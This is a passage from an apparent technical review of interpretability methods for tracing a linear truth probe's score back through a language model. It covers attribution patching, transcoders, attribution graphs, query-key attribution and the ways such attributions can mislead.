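Exact measurements can improve the estimates where curvature does not. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the error in a component's estimated effect tends to be similar across many prompts of one task. They patched components exactly on some prompts and used the average errors to correct the estimates on others. For factual completion, this reduced the error in the components' average effects by 75 to 79%. These studies all measured effects on output tokens. The errors may be smaller for a probe in a middle layer, because there are fewer nonlinear steps between the patched component and the probe.

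### Which methods locate circuits best?

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections among them, that together perform a computation. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared methods for finding circuits on four tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. For each method, they kept the connections it ranked highest, patched all the others with activations from a twin prompt, and calculated how much of the model's preference for the correct answer survived:

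faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing kept)],

where m is a difference between two logits. They repeated this for circuits of many sizes and measured how far faithfulness was from 1 overall, so that lower scores are better.

Attribution patching of connections, with integrated gradients along a path between the two prompts' input embeddings, did best on average. Surprisingly, exact patching of every connection was not reliably better than the estimates. On the name-completion task, exact patching scored 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5-0.5B, where the best gradient method scored 0.01 and a random choice of connections scored 0.72. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests each connection alone, whereas building a circuit removes many at once. The gradient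 methods also assess connections individually, so a ranking of single components can be misleading about what a group of them does.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that two approaches were particularly effective in a shared task on the same benchmark. One team combined the scores of several methods, and another discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign when the team resampled the data. Both approaches are easy to apply to a probe score, but the benchmark measures output logits, so it can't show which method is best for tracing probes.

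### A case from factual recall

The Google DeepMind researchers who found the baseball neuron were studying how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. They used path patching to identify the components that wrote the sport directly into the output, notably head 20 in layer 16, which attends to the last token of the athlete's name.

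The probe needed no training. Multiplying the head's weights by the unembedding vectors for the three sports gave one direction per sport, and the probe read the residual stream at the last name token along those directions. Replacing the rest of the model with this probe lowered accuracy from 100% to 98%. When applied to earlier layers, the probe reached about 90% accuracy by layer 6.

Heads in the first two layers combine the parts of an athlete's name at its last token, and the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 look up the athlete's sport. The sport is hard to decode linearly before those MLPs, so direct attribution would assign little of the probe's score to the early heads, even though the lookup depends on them.

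Google DeepMind then tested whether the MLPs work in parallel or build on one another. If single neurons detect "Michael" and "Jordan" together and write "basketball" directly to the residual stream, no MLP needs another's output. They mean-ablated the path between each pair of MLP layers and measured the probe's accuracy on the residual stream at layer 6. Each ablation changed what one MLP received from another but left the earlier MLP's direct contribution to the probe in place, so a drop in accuracy would mean that the later MLP had depended on the earlier one.

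Accuracy fell significantly, especially for paths that start at the MLP in layer 2. Replacing the outputs with those for another athlete gave similar results. This suggests that the layer-2 MLP produces an intermediate result that later MLPs use. The model's loss changed much more than its accuracy, because weakening one of several contributions often leaves the answer on the same side of the threshold. For the same reason, a probe's score is usually more sensitive than its accuracy in such experiments.

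The drops don't prove that the lookup has an intermediate step. The layer-2 MLP might apply a fixed transformation, such as doubling the embedding of the surname, that later MLPs have learned to rely on. Ablating the layer-2 MLP would then disrupt the later ones even though it retrieves no information itself.

A separate test gave stronger evidence by measuring how much more strongly a neuron responds to a full name than the separate effects of the first name and surname would predict. For neurons that feed the layer-16 head, typically only about 23% of this excess came from the neuron's own nonlinear step. The rest was already present in its input, so earlier layers had begun to combine the names. The researchers could not determine what the intermediate result represents and considered their attempt to reverse-engineer the lookup mostly a failure.

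## How can the trace be followed back to the input?

Patching can show that an early component affects a probe's score, but not what information the component passed on. To find out, we can carry the probe direction backwards through the model and work out, at each step, what the earlier activations had to contain for the score to rise. This requires only matrix multiplication for attention heads if we take their attention patterns as given, but it is harder for MLP layers.

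### Carrying the probe direction back through attention heads

If we hold a head's attention weights fixed, the head is linear. Let W be the matrix that combines its value and output matrices. Leaving layer normalisation aside, a source token with residual stream x and attention weight α then adds

α w·(Wx) = α (Wᵀw)·x

to the probe score, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The vector Wᵀw is a direction in the residual stream at the source token, and it does there what w does at the position the probe reads.

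Take head B from the worked example, with w = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that the rows of its matrix W are (0, −0.5) and (2, 0). Suppose also that the residual stream is (2, 0) at "Tokyo" and (2, 5) at "Japan". Multiplying these by W gives (0, 4) and (−2.5, 4), the same vectors as in the earlier table of source tokens. Going backwards instead,

Wᵀw = (2 × 0.8, −0.5 × 0.6) = (1.6, −0.3).

This direction gives 3.2 at "Tokyo" and 1.7 at "Japan". Multiplying these values by the attention weights, 0.1 and 0.4 respectively, gives the same contributions as before, 0.32 and 0.68.

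The earlier direction shows that head B picks up mostly the first entry of the residual stream, whereas w gives more weight to the second. Applying w unchanged at "Japan" would give 5.2, but 4.0 of that comes from the second entry, which head B turns into a negative contribution. A signal at an earlier token can therefore reach the probe without lying along w there.

Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) call this method observable propagation. They start with an "observable", a weighted sum of output logits such as the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he", and carry it back through the unembedding matrix and then through the heads on a chosen path. A probe direction can replace the observable, which removes the need for the unembedding step. The same calculation can be repeated for earlier heads. If an earlier head with matrix V copied information from "Tokyo" to "Japan", the relevant direction at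 "Tokyo" before that copying is VᵀWᵀw, and the contribution is scaled down by both heads' attention weights.

The method needs no labelled data beyond any used to choose w, because the directions come from the model's own weights. In their tests, layer normalisation changed the directions very little, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between those computed with and without it. They also found that the model used the same directions to predict a pronoun from a name as to predict an occupation from a name. The drawback is the number of paths. Llama-3.1-8B has 122,880 paths through exactly two heads in different layers below a probe that reads it after layer 16, before counting token positions.

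### Why MLP layers break the chain

An MLP has no single matrix W to transpose. Like the ReLU neuron in the previous section, its neurons can respond to a small input change on one prompt but not on another, so the direction that matters at the MLP's input depends on the prompt.

Dunefsky and Cohan use a local linear approximation, taking the gradient at a chosen input as the direction. Because the approximation is local, the direction can be wrong for inputs some distance from the chosen one. Attribution patching relies on the same approximation.

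The other two remedies divide the MLP into small units. Each unit reads the residual stream along one direction, applies its nonlinear step to the resulting number, and writes along another direction. Once we know how active a unit was on a prompt, we can credit it for what it wrote and continue the trace from the direction it reads.

### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer with many more units, called sparse features, of which only a few are active at once. Researchers train it to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, along which it reads, and a decoder vector dᵢ, along which it writes. If its activation is aᵢ, the MLP's output is approximately the sum of all the aᵢdᵢ plus a constant. At the position the probe reads, feature i adds

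aᵢ (w·dᵢ)

directly to the probe score. It adds aᵢ(eⱼ·dᵢ) to the input of a later feature j at the same token. As *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out, only the activation depends on the prompt, while the product of the two vectors is fixed.

In the worked example, the MLP contributed 0.8 to the true statement's score and 0.4 to the false one's. A transcoder might explain these contributions with two features, each with the decoder vector (0, 0.5). One responds to any country name, so its activation is 1 on both statements. The other responds to a city paired with its own country, so its activation is 1 on the true statement only. Each feature adds 0.4 to the score when active, so the second accounts for the whole difference, and the trace continues from its encoder vector.

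Sparse autoencoders also produce sparse features, but they reconstruct an activation from itself. A path from one autoencoder feature to a later one must still pass through the original MLP, whereas a transcoder replaces that MLP.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed the cross-layer transcoder, a version in which each feature reads at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A single feature can therefore represent information that several consecutive MLPs would otherwise appear to pass along. The team trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

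When the largest transcoder replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. The original model had completed all of these prompts correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate may be higher on easier text.

### Tracing through single neurons

The units can also be the MLP's own neurons, which require no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Many researchers had considered neurons unsuitable because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and because they expected a circuit of neurons to be very large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons were wrong to use the entries of the MLP's output vector. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

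Work from the research organisation Transluce also replaces the gradient with a different linear approximation. Llama's neurons use the function z·σ(z), where σ is the logistic function. At z = 2 the output is 1.76, but the slope is 1.09, so multiplying the slope by the input credits the input with 2.18. The method instead holds σ(z) fixed at 0.88, so the input receives 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, which equals the output. Llama's MLPs also multiply pairs of numbers, and the method gives each number half the credit so that it doesn't count the product twice. One backward pass then gives a score for every neuron.

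A test on Llama-3.1-8B used sentences in which the verb has to agree with the subject, such as "The parents are". A circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly sufficient to produce the model's preference for the correct verb, and ablating it removed nearly all of that preference. About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour.

Multi-step recall takes more neurons. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The automatic trace returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

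The 23 neurons are easy to interpret, but they were selected using automatically generated descriptions, and a more complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. There are even more connections than neurons. In the verb task, a circuit needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to preserve over 80% of the model's preference.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph combines these steps for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it from transcoder features as follows:

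1. Run the model and write each MLP's output as the sum of its transcoder features plus an error term, which contains whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. With the error terms included, every activation matches the original model's.
2. Choose the target, a single number to explain, such as the logit of the next token.
3. Freeze the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation at their values from this run. The target is now a linear function of the token embeddings, feature activations and error terms, apart from constants.
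4. Run one backward pass from the target, stopping the gradient at MLP outputs. This gives the direct influence of every earlier node.
5. Make each active feature the target in turn, starting the backward pass from its encoder vector.
6. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes and connections with the most influence on the original target, whether direct or through other features.

The influence of a source s on a target t is

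A(s→t) = a_s × weight(s→t),

where a_s is the source's activation and the weight adds up all the linear routes between them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the two kinds of route: a feature's effect can travel along the residual stream alone, or it can also pass through the value and output matrices of frozen heads. In the second case it can reach a different token. The influences on a feature add up to its input before the nonlinear step, constants aside.

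Pruning matters because a prompt of a few hundred words can activate tens of thousands of features. With about a hundred active features per token, even short prompts can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten, which reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The result often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so they group similar features by hand.

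The graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote naming any sport, and the other runs from features for Michael Jordan to features for basketball. Suppressing either starting group had a large effect on the logit for "basketball" but much less effect on the other group, as expected if the paths are parallel. These interventions froze the attention weights, so they did not test effects that pass through a change in attention.

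Error terms have no incoming connections, so the trace ends wherever it reaches one. The replacement score measures how much of the influence runs through features rather than error terms. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a transcoder that distributed a budget of 360 active features per token across the layers scored 0.04 higher than one with the same budget but a fixed number per layer. An older design came second even though it reconstructed the MLPs least accurately of the four tested. It had 452 active features per token, which gave the influence more paths through features. A higher replacement score therefore doesn't always mean that a transcoder is more accurate.

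### Making a probe score the target

To trace a probe score, the backward pass starts from w at the layer and position that the probe reads, rather than from a token's unembedding vector at the final layer, as it would for that token's logit. The construction is otherwise the same. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) make this substitution. Layers above the probe drop out of the graph, and pruning keeps whatever influences the probe score, so the graph can look quite different from one for the model's next token.

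Like the terms of direct attribution, the connections into the target add up to the probe score, apart from constants. But they divide the score differently, because attention heads are not nodes in the graph. In the worked example, direct attribution gives head B a term of 1.0. An attribution graph would instead divide that 1.0 among the embeddings, features and errors that produced the residual stream at "Tokyo" and "Japan".

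As with direct attribution, finding which features contribute equally to both scores requires a comparison, in this case with a second graph for the false twin.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that builds these graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. Earlier open-source work stopped at 2 billion. The library also lets users change a feature's activation and observe the result. By default, it traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer already cover 95% of the probability. According to its description, the target can also be any function of the logits. A probe in a middle layer is not such a function, so tracing one means supplying w as the starting vector.

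### What frozen attention leaves out

Freezing the attention weights lets us follow information from one token to another, but the graph can't show why a head attended to one token and not another, which is sometimes the main thing to explain. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice question that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers with "B". The original graph contained a direct connection from the letter "B" in the list of options to the output "B", but it didn't show how the model had selected that option.

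Kamath and colleagues fill this gap with query-key attribution. Before the softmax turns them into weights, a head's attention scores depend on two activations: the residual stream at the current token (the query side) and at the source token (the key side). If we write each of these as a sum of sparse features, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs,

attention score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (fᵢᵀ M gⱼ) + terms for constants and errors,

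where fᵢ and gⱼ are feature vectors on the query and key sides, aᵢ and aⱼ are their activations, and M combines the head's query and key matrices. Sorting the pairs by size shows which combinations made the head attend. In the multiple-choice example, they included features for a correct answer on the key side.

Following the trace also requires knowing which attention heads carried each connection. This is difficult with transcoders, because the number of head sequences a connection can pass through grows exponentially with the number of layers it spans. Kamath and colleagues therefore switched to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. Each connection then spans one layer, and its attention part splits exactly among that layer's heads. However, the influences that pass through MLPs are no longer linear.

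One of their case studies examines something close to what a truth probe measures. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers expected the model to work out the banana's color and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. A feature for plausible properties was active on the "yellow" prompt, and a feature for discordant statements was active on the "red" prompt. Both received strong inputs from features at "banana", and the differences between those inputs didn't explain the different outcomes.

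The difference lay in which heads carried the inputs. The "concordance heads" attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and the "discordance heads" did so when they didn't. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse. On the "yellow" prompt, the researchers added a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one in these heads' query-side input. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

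If a truth probe reads a signal produced in this way, a graph with frozen attention would lead back to "banana" on both prompts and miss the comparison that determined the score. The evidence comes from a few prompts in one model, and Kamath and colleagues call their account preliminary. Query-key attribution explains attention scores, but each attention weight depends on the scores of all the source tokens, so a researcher has to inspect the other tokens' scores by hand to see why a head didn't attend elsewhere.

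### ACC++

ACC++, which Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) present in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, takes this competition into account. It works on the original model and needs only one forward pass. To explain why a head attended from one token to another, it proceeds in four steps:

1. Select the head and the pair of tokens.
2. Split the residual stream at the attending token into the outputs of the earlier components.
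3. Split each output further along the head's singular directions, which are pairs of query and key directions that together make up its query-key matrix. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, then remove them one at a time from the top until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the attention.

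The method treats the source token the same way, then repeats the process for any heads that wrote the signals. Measuring the weight after the softmax matters because a signal that adds 5 to every source token's attention score leaves all the weights unchanged. ACC++'s predecessor used a linear substitute for the weights and included many unnecessary components. When Gemma-2-2B completed sentences with the right name, the average circuit shrank from 688 nodes and 7,086 connections to 87 nodes and 215 connections.

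Franco and colleagues start from components that directly affect the logits, but a trace for a probe could start from the components that direct attribution identifies as contributing to the probe's score. Their results also suggest tracing a probe on more than one wording. In GPT-2 small, the same late head attends to the right name whether that name comes first or second in the opening clause, but the signals it receives depend on the order. Several earlier heads mark the name as the second item of a pair when it comes second, while the signals are more general cues about sentence structure when it comes first.

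A language model described each signal, and another check tested whether the description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than it fitted random text. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2-2B. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, which transcoders do.

### Making attention sparse

Another approach also replaces attention layers with sparse units, so that one graph covers both attention and MLP layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combined such units with transcoders in a two-layer model and traced how the model continued a repeated sequence. This model was too small to show much else. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the Neuronpedia website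 could generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention unit, the graphs list the pairs of query and key features that contributed most.

Researchers can also retrain the model itself to attend to fewer tokens. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), a version of GPT-2 retrained this way needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens to account for 90% of the attribution. Computing a graph that included attention took minutes instead of hours. However, the trace explains the retrained model, which might produce the probe's score differently from the original. A probe fitted to the original model would also need refitting.

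## What makes these attributions unreliable?

An attribution can mislead about what produced the probe score even when its terms add up exactly to that score. One problem is that different probe directions can give the same scores but different attributions. The other problems come from the model, whose components partly cancel one another's effects, and from the interventions and sparse features that researchers use for tracing.

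### Many directions give the same scores

Suppose that two components always write +5 and −5 along a direction u of length 1, and that nothing else writes along it. The two outputs cancel, so u·x = 0 for every activation x, and

(w + u)·x = w·x + u·x = w·x.

The probes w and w + u therefore give every activation the same score, so they have the same accuracy on any dataset. Yet switching from w to w + u adds 5 to one component's term and subtracts 5 from the other's. Switching to w + 10u instead would add 50 and subtract 50.

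Comparing a true statement with its false counterpart removes these terms only because the two components' outputs are the same for both statements. If the components wrote +5 and −5 on true statements but +3 and −3 on false ones, their outputs would still cancel on both, but attribution with w + u would assign them +2 and −2 of the difference in score.

The difference of class means avoids this case. Its weight along u is the average of u·x over true statements minus the average over false ones, and both averages are zero. Logistic regression with a penalty on the length of w also avoids it, because giving w a component along u makes it longer without improving the fit.

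In a trained model, the cancellation is more likely to be nearly exact, and this is a bigger problem for probes that correct for covariance. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, multiplies the difference of class means by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. Along each principal direction (one of a set of axes along which the activations vary independently of one another, in the sense of having no correlation), this gives

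weight = difference between class means / variance.

Dividing by the variance is meant to reduce the weight on noisy directions, but it can also put a large weight on directions that barely vary. Suppose the truth signal lies along a direction with variance 4, where the class means differ by 2. Its weight is 2 / 4 = 0.5. Along u, the imperfect cancellation leaves a variance of 0.0001, and the class means differ by 0.001 by chance, so the weight is 0.001 / 0.0001 = 10. This direction adds only 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 to the average score difference between the classes, compared with 0.5 × 2 = 1 from the truth signal. But the two components that write about +5 and −5 along u now get terms of about +50 and −50, which are far larger than anything else in the attribution.

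Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found the same weakness in least-squares probes, which predict a number such as a year. With n examples and a penalty of strength λ on the length of w,

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n).

Without a regularization penalty, directions in which the activations vary little can dominate the probe's weights. As the penalty strength λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariance between the activations and the label, which for a two-class label is proportional to the difference between the class means.

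They trained such probes to read people's birth years from layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts. To test a direction, they copied an activation's value along it from one person's prompt to another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match the first person's. With the unpenalised probe, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With the best penalty, it fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended.

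A probe can predict held-out data well and still use a bad direction. In a small transformer trained on sequences of symbols, the unpenalised probe had less than a tenth of the penalised probe's error on new sequences, but changing the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the output. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the probe to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, 91.5% of its squared weight lay on a single direction with almost no variance. Held-out data did reveal the problem in Llama, where the unpenalised probe's prediction error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones.

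Their remedy is to try a range of penalties and keep the one whose direction best controls the output. Too strong a penalty made the results worse again, so the difference of class means is not always the best choice. The remedy also assumes that the model uses the information, which is one of the things tracing a truth probe is meant to test. The experiments covered only one language model and continuous targets, whereas many truth probes are logistic. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), identifying the direction a model uses requires constraints such as sparsity in addition to interventions.

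### Components that undo each other's work

Direct attribution includes everything that components wrote along w, even if later components removed it. If an MLP writes +5 and a later head clears it by writing −5, both get large terms even though they cancel out. This may have happened when O'Neill and colleagues traced a probe for unsupported statements and found that the MLP in layer 9 pushed strongly against those in layers 7 and 8. Their averages don't show whether layer 9 was erasing what the earlier layers wrote or adding independent evidence for the opposite conclusion.

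Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how much of a new direction written into the residual stream is erased before the output, using a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. About a tenth of the direction remained when it was written before the second layer, and up to eight tenths remained when it was written in the last third of the model.

Cancellation also makes it hard to say how many components a result depends on. Oskin attributed the logit of the predicted token to 46,080 small units, namely single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads, and counted how many it took to reach 90% of the total. The count depended on which total he used:

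| Total | Median number of units needed for 90% |
|---|---|
| All contributions, with their signs | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 11,974 |
| Absolute values of all contributions | 23,971 |

All three rows use the same predictions and contributions. The counts differ so much because, in the median case, the negative contributions totaled 20 times the net result in size. If the net is 1, the negatives sum to −20, the positives to 21 and the absolute values to 41. A few large positive contributions can reach 90% of the net, which is 0.9, but it takes thousands of small ones to reach 90% of the absolute total, which is 36.9.

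Oskin argues for the signed total because the opposing contributions are spread thinly over the model and don't form a competing circuit. Ablation partly supports this. Removing the 13 highest-ranked units was enough to change the median prediction, whereas removing random units changed at most 5% of predictions. However, when a few units reach 90% of the signed total, the others may still contribute, with positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel. A claim that ten heads account for 90% of a probe's score is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which total it refers to.

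Ablation can understate a unit's contribution because the rest of the model can compensate, an effect known as self-repair. When Oskin removed the top 4, 16 or 64 units, the token's logit fell by only 42 to 50% of what their contributions predicted, because the remaining units' outputs changed and made up the rest.

If a component's effect is very different when it is path-patched directly to the probe than when it is patched ordinarily, that is a sign of erasure or self-repair. Both have less opportunity to occur when the probe is in an early or middle layer, because only the components between the ablated one and the probe can respond.

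### Changes in an activation's length

Attribution methods usually hold the divisor in layer normalisation fixed, as Chen and colleagues do when they pass credit back through a model. These methods therefore give a component no credit for changing the divisor.

Direct attribution can miss a component that lowers the probe's score only by making the activation longer. Suppose a probe with w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) reads activations after the model has divided them by their length. The activation (3, 4, 0) has length 5, so its score is 5/5 = 1. If another component adds (0, 0, 12), the length rises to 13 and the score falls to 5/13, or about 0.38. Direct attribution assigns that component zero because w·(0, 0, 12) = 0, although removing it would raise the score by 0.62. A gradient estimate that lets the divisor vary assigns it −0.33, which has the right sign but is only about half the true effect.

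If the component wrote this vector only on false statements, its term would still be zero, even though it would be the only reason the probe could separate false statements from true ones. A later section describes a toy model in which normalisation creates the truth signal.

This problem affects ablation results too. Removing components generally shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and inflates all the logits together. When Oskin measured damage by the predicted token's logit in GPT-2, the ratio of actual to predicted damage was negative, as if removing the components that supported a token had helped it. He avoided this by measuring the difference between the token's logit and that of its strongest competitor, because a shift common to all logits cancels when one is subtracted from another.

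A probe that outputs a single score has no competing score to subtract. Instead, one can remove the component, recompute the normalization divisor, and report how much both the score and the activation's length change. Probing the raw residual stream avoids the normalization problem only until the trace goes back through an attention head or an MLP.

### Patching can wake an unused pathway

Researchers often patch only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, for instance to test whether a model uses what a probe reads. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

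x(patched) = x(B) + [v·x(A) − v·x(B)] v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can change the output in the expected way through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number z to its output through three hidden units:

h = (z, 0, z), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = z.

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. If we patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two units, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third unit. This happens because the first unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds part of that difference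 to the normally inactive second unit.

They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. Patching along a direction that DAS found inside the layer 8 MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the MLP's entire hidden activation slightly strengthened the preference. The MLP has 3,072 neurons and outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no effect on the output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with its reduction falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

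Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the term "illusion" and pointed out that the test also fails the toy network's third unit, the unit that produces the output. Removing the part of its direction that the output ignores leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. They also considered the evidence from GPT-2 weak, since the MLP patches changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this second objection, arguing that several components usually share a task, so one that consistently shifts the logits can matter without changing the answer by itself. They also acknowledged that rotating the coordinates can swap the roles of the toy network's units, but in a real model such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

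So the decomposition test can reject a genuine direction, but this doesn't show how often patches work through unused pathways. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls these "hidden pathways", meaning parts of a model that are inactive on ordinary inputs of a given kind but influence its behaviour under an intervention. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which patches relied on them.

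On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100% of DAS's successful patches depended mostly on a planted pathway, for three of the four kinds of pathway planted. Patches that succeeded this way looked no less normal than others. On the same task, nearest-neighbour distance from ordinary activations did worse than chance at identifying which patches had used a planted pathway.

Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem in the unmodified models. They forced later neurons to stay within the ranges they take in ordinary runs with the same output, and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared. By this test, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended on abnormal activity. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on a verb-agreement task looked suspicious when they made DAS search outside the most obvious directions. The test can miss cases in which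 each neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is abnormal. When the researchers planted such cases, the test caught at most 2.6% of them.

A probe's direction w could combine a direction that varies with truth but has no effect on the output with one that is normally constant but could affect the output. Probe training should be less likely than DAS to produce such a combination, because it doesn't optimise w for patching. If patching along w has a large effect but patching the whole activation has little or none, that would be a reason to suspect this has happened.

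### What sparse features leave out

A sparse autoencoder or transcoder reproduces an activation only approximately. If aᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ its decoder vector, d₀ a constant vector and e the reconstruction error, then

w·x = Σ aᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·d₀ + w·e.

Leaving out the last term can be risky even if the reconstruction looks good, because the autoencoder minimises the overall length of e, not its size along w. If the activation has length 100, e has length 5 and the probe direction has length 1, the omission can shift the score by up to 5 points in either direction. That may be more than the difference in score between a true statement and its false counterpart.

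*Decodability is Not Causality* uses this decomposition to approximate which features a probe reads within the autoencoder's reconstruction. It ranks the features by the size of w·dᵢ alone, so a highly ranked feature can contribute nothing to the score on a prompt where it is inactive.

Attribution graphs represent reconstruction error as a separate node. An attribution for a probe can likewise report the error's contribution to the score on each prompt, w·e, where w is the probe's weight vector and e is the reconstruction error. One can also run the probe on the reconstructed activation. If the probe's classification changes, the features do not explain the original score, however interpretable they are.

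### Several circuits for one function

Even an accurate trace may find only one of several circuits that can do the same job. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that could complete sentences with the right name when all other connections were set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and were both 100% accurate, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of their combined total.

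As the researchers extended the search to 20 circuits, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They found one circuit with only three connections, and for each of the three, they could still find good circuits that didn't include it. They argue that several circuits coexist in the normal model, unlike backup heads, which stay largely inactive until an ablation disables the usual heads.

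The paper's own results are reason for some caution about that conclusion. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%. The second circuit is not an independent backup, because either the 96 shared connections are crucial or it works only when the rest of the model is inactive.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds more agreement. In a sequence-copying task, the circuits for words of different frequency had different structures, but the connections shared by at least three of the four frequency bands recovered at least 99% of a full circuit's accuracy in all but the smallest model. The contrast with GPT-2 may partly reflect the search methods, since only one of them actively avoided overlap. Oskin started his search for a sufficient set of units from different places and got an intermediate result. About half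 of the resulting pairs of sets shared at least half their members, and a fifth shared none.

Finding one circuit that produces a probe score doesn't rule out other routes to the same score in the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends extracting a circuit several times, keeping the connections that appear in most runs, and testing each circuit on inputs that weren't used to find it.

### Truth directions change with layer and task

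So far, the target of the trace has been fixed, but the truth direction may differ between layers and tasks. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on nine tasks. The tasks ranged from statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" to counting the cities in a list that belong to a country and doing sums with up to three operations.

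The probe for simple statements about cities was nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. But between layers 4 and 10, it ranked negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC close to 0. It began to rank them correctly in the middle layers.

Poulis and colleagues compared two directions: a general one that separates true from false in the same way for all statements, and a reversing one that flips when a statement is negated. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. Each explained about 33% by layer 12, and the general direction explained more after that. A trace of the layer-7 probe could therefore be correct and still lead to components that match cities with countries, regardless of whether the statement contains the word "not".

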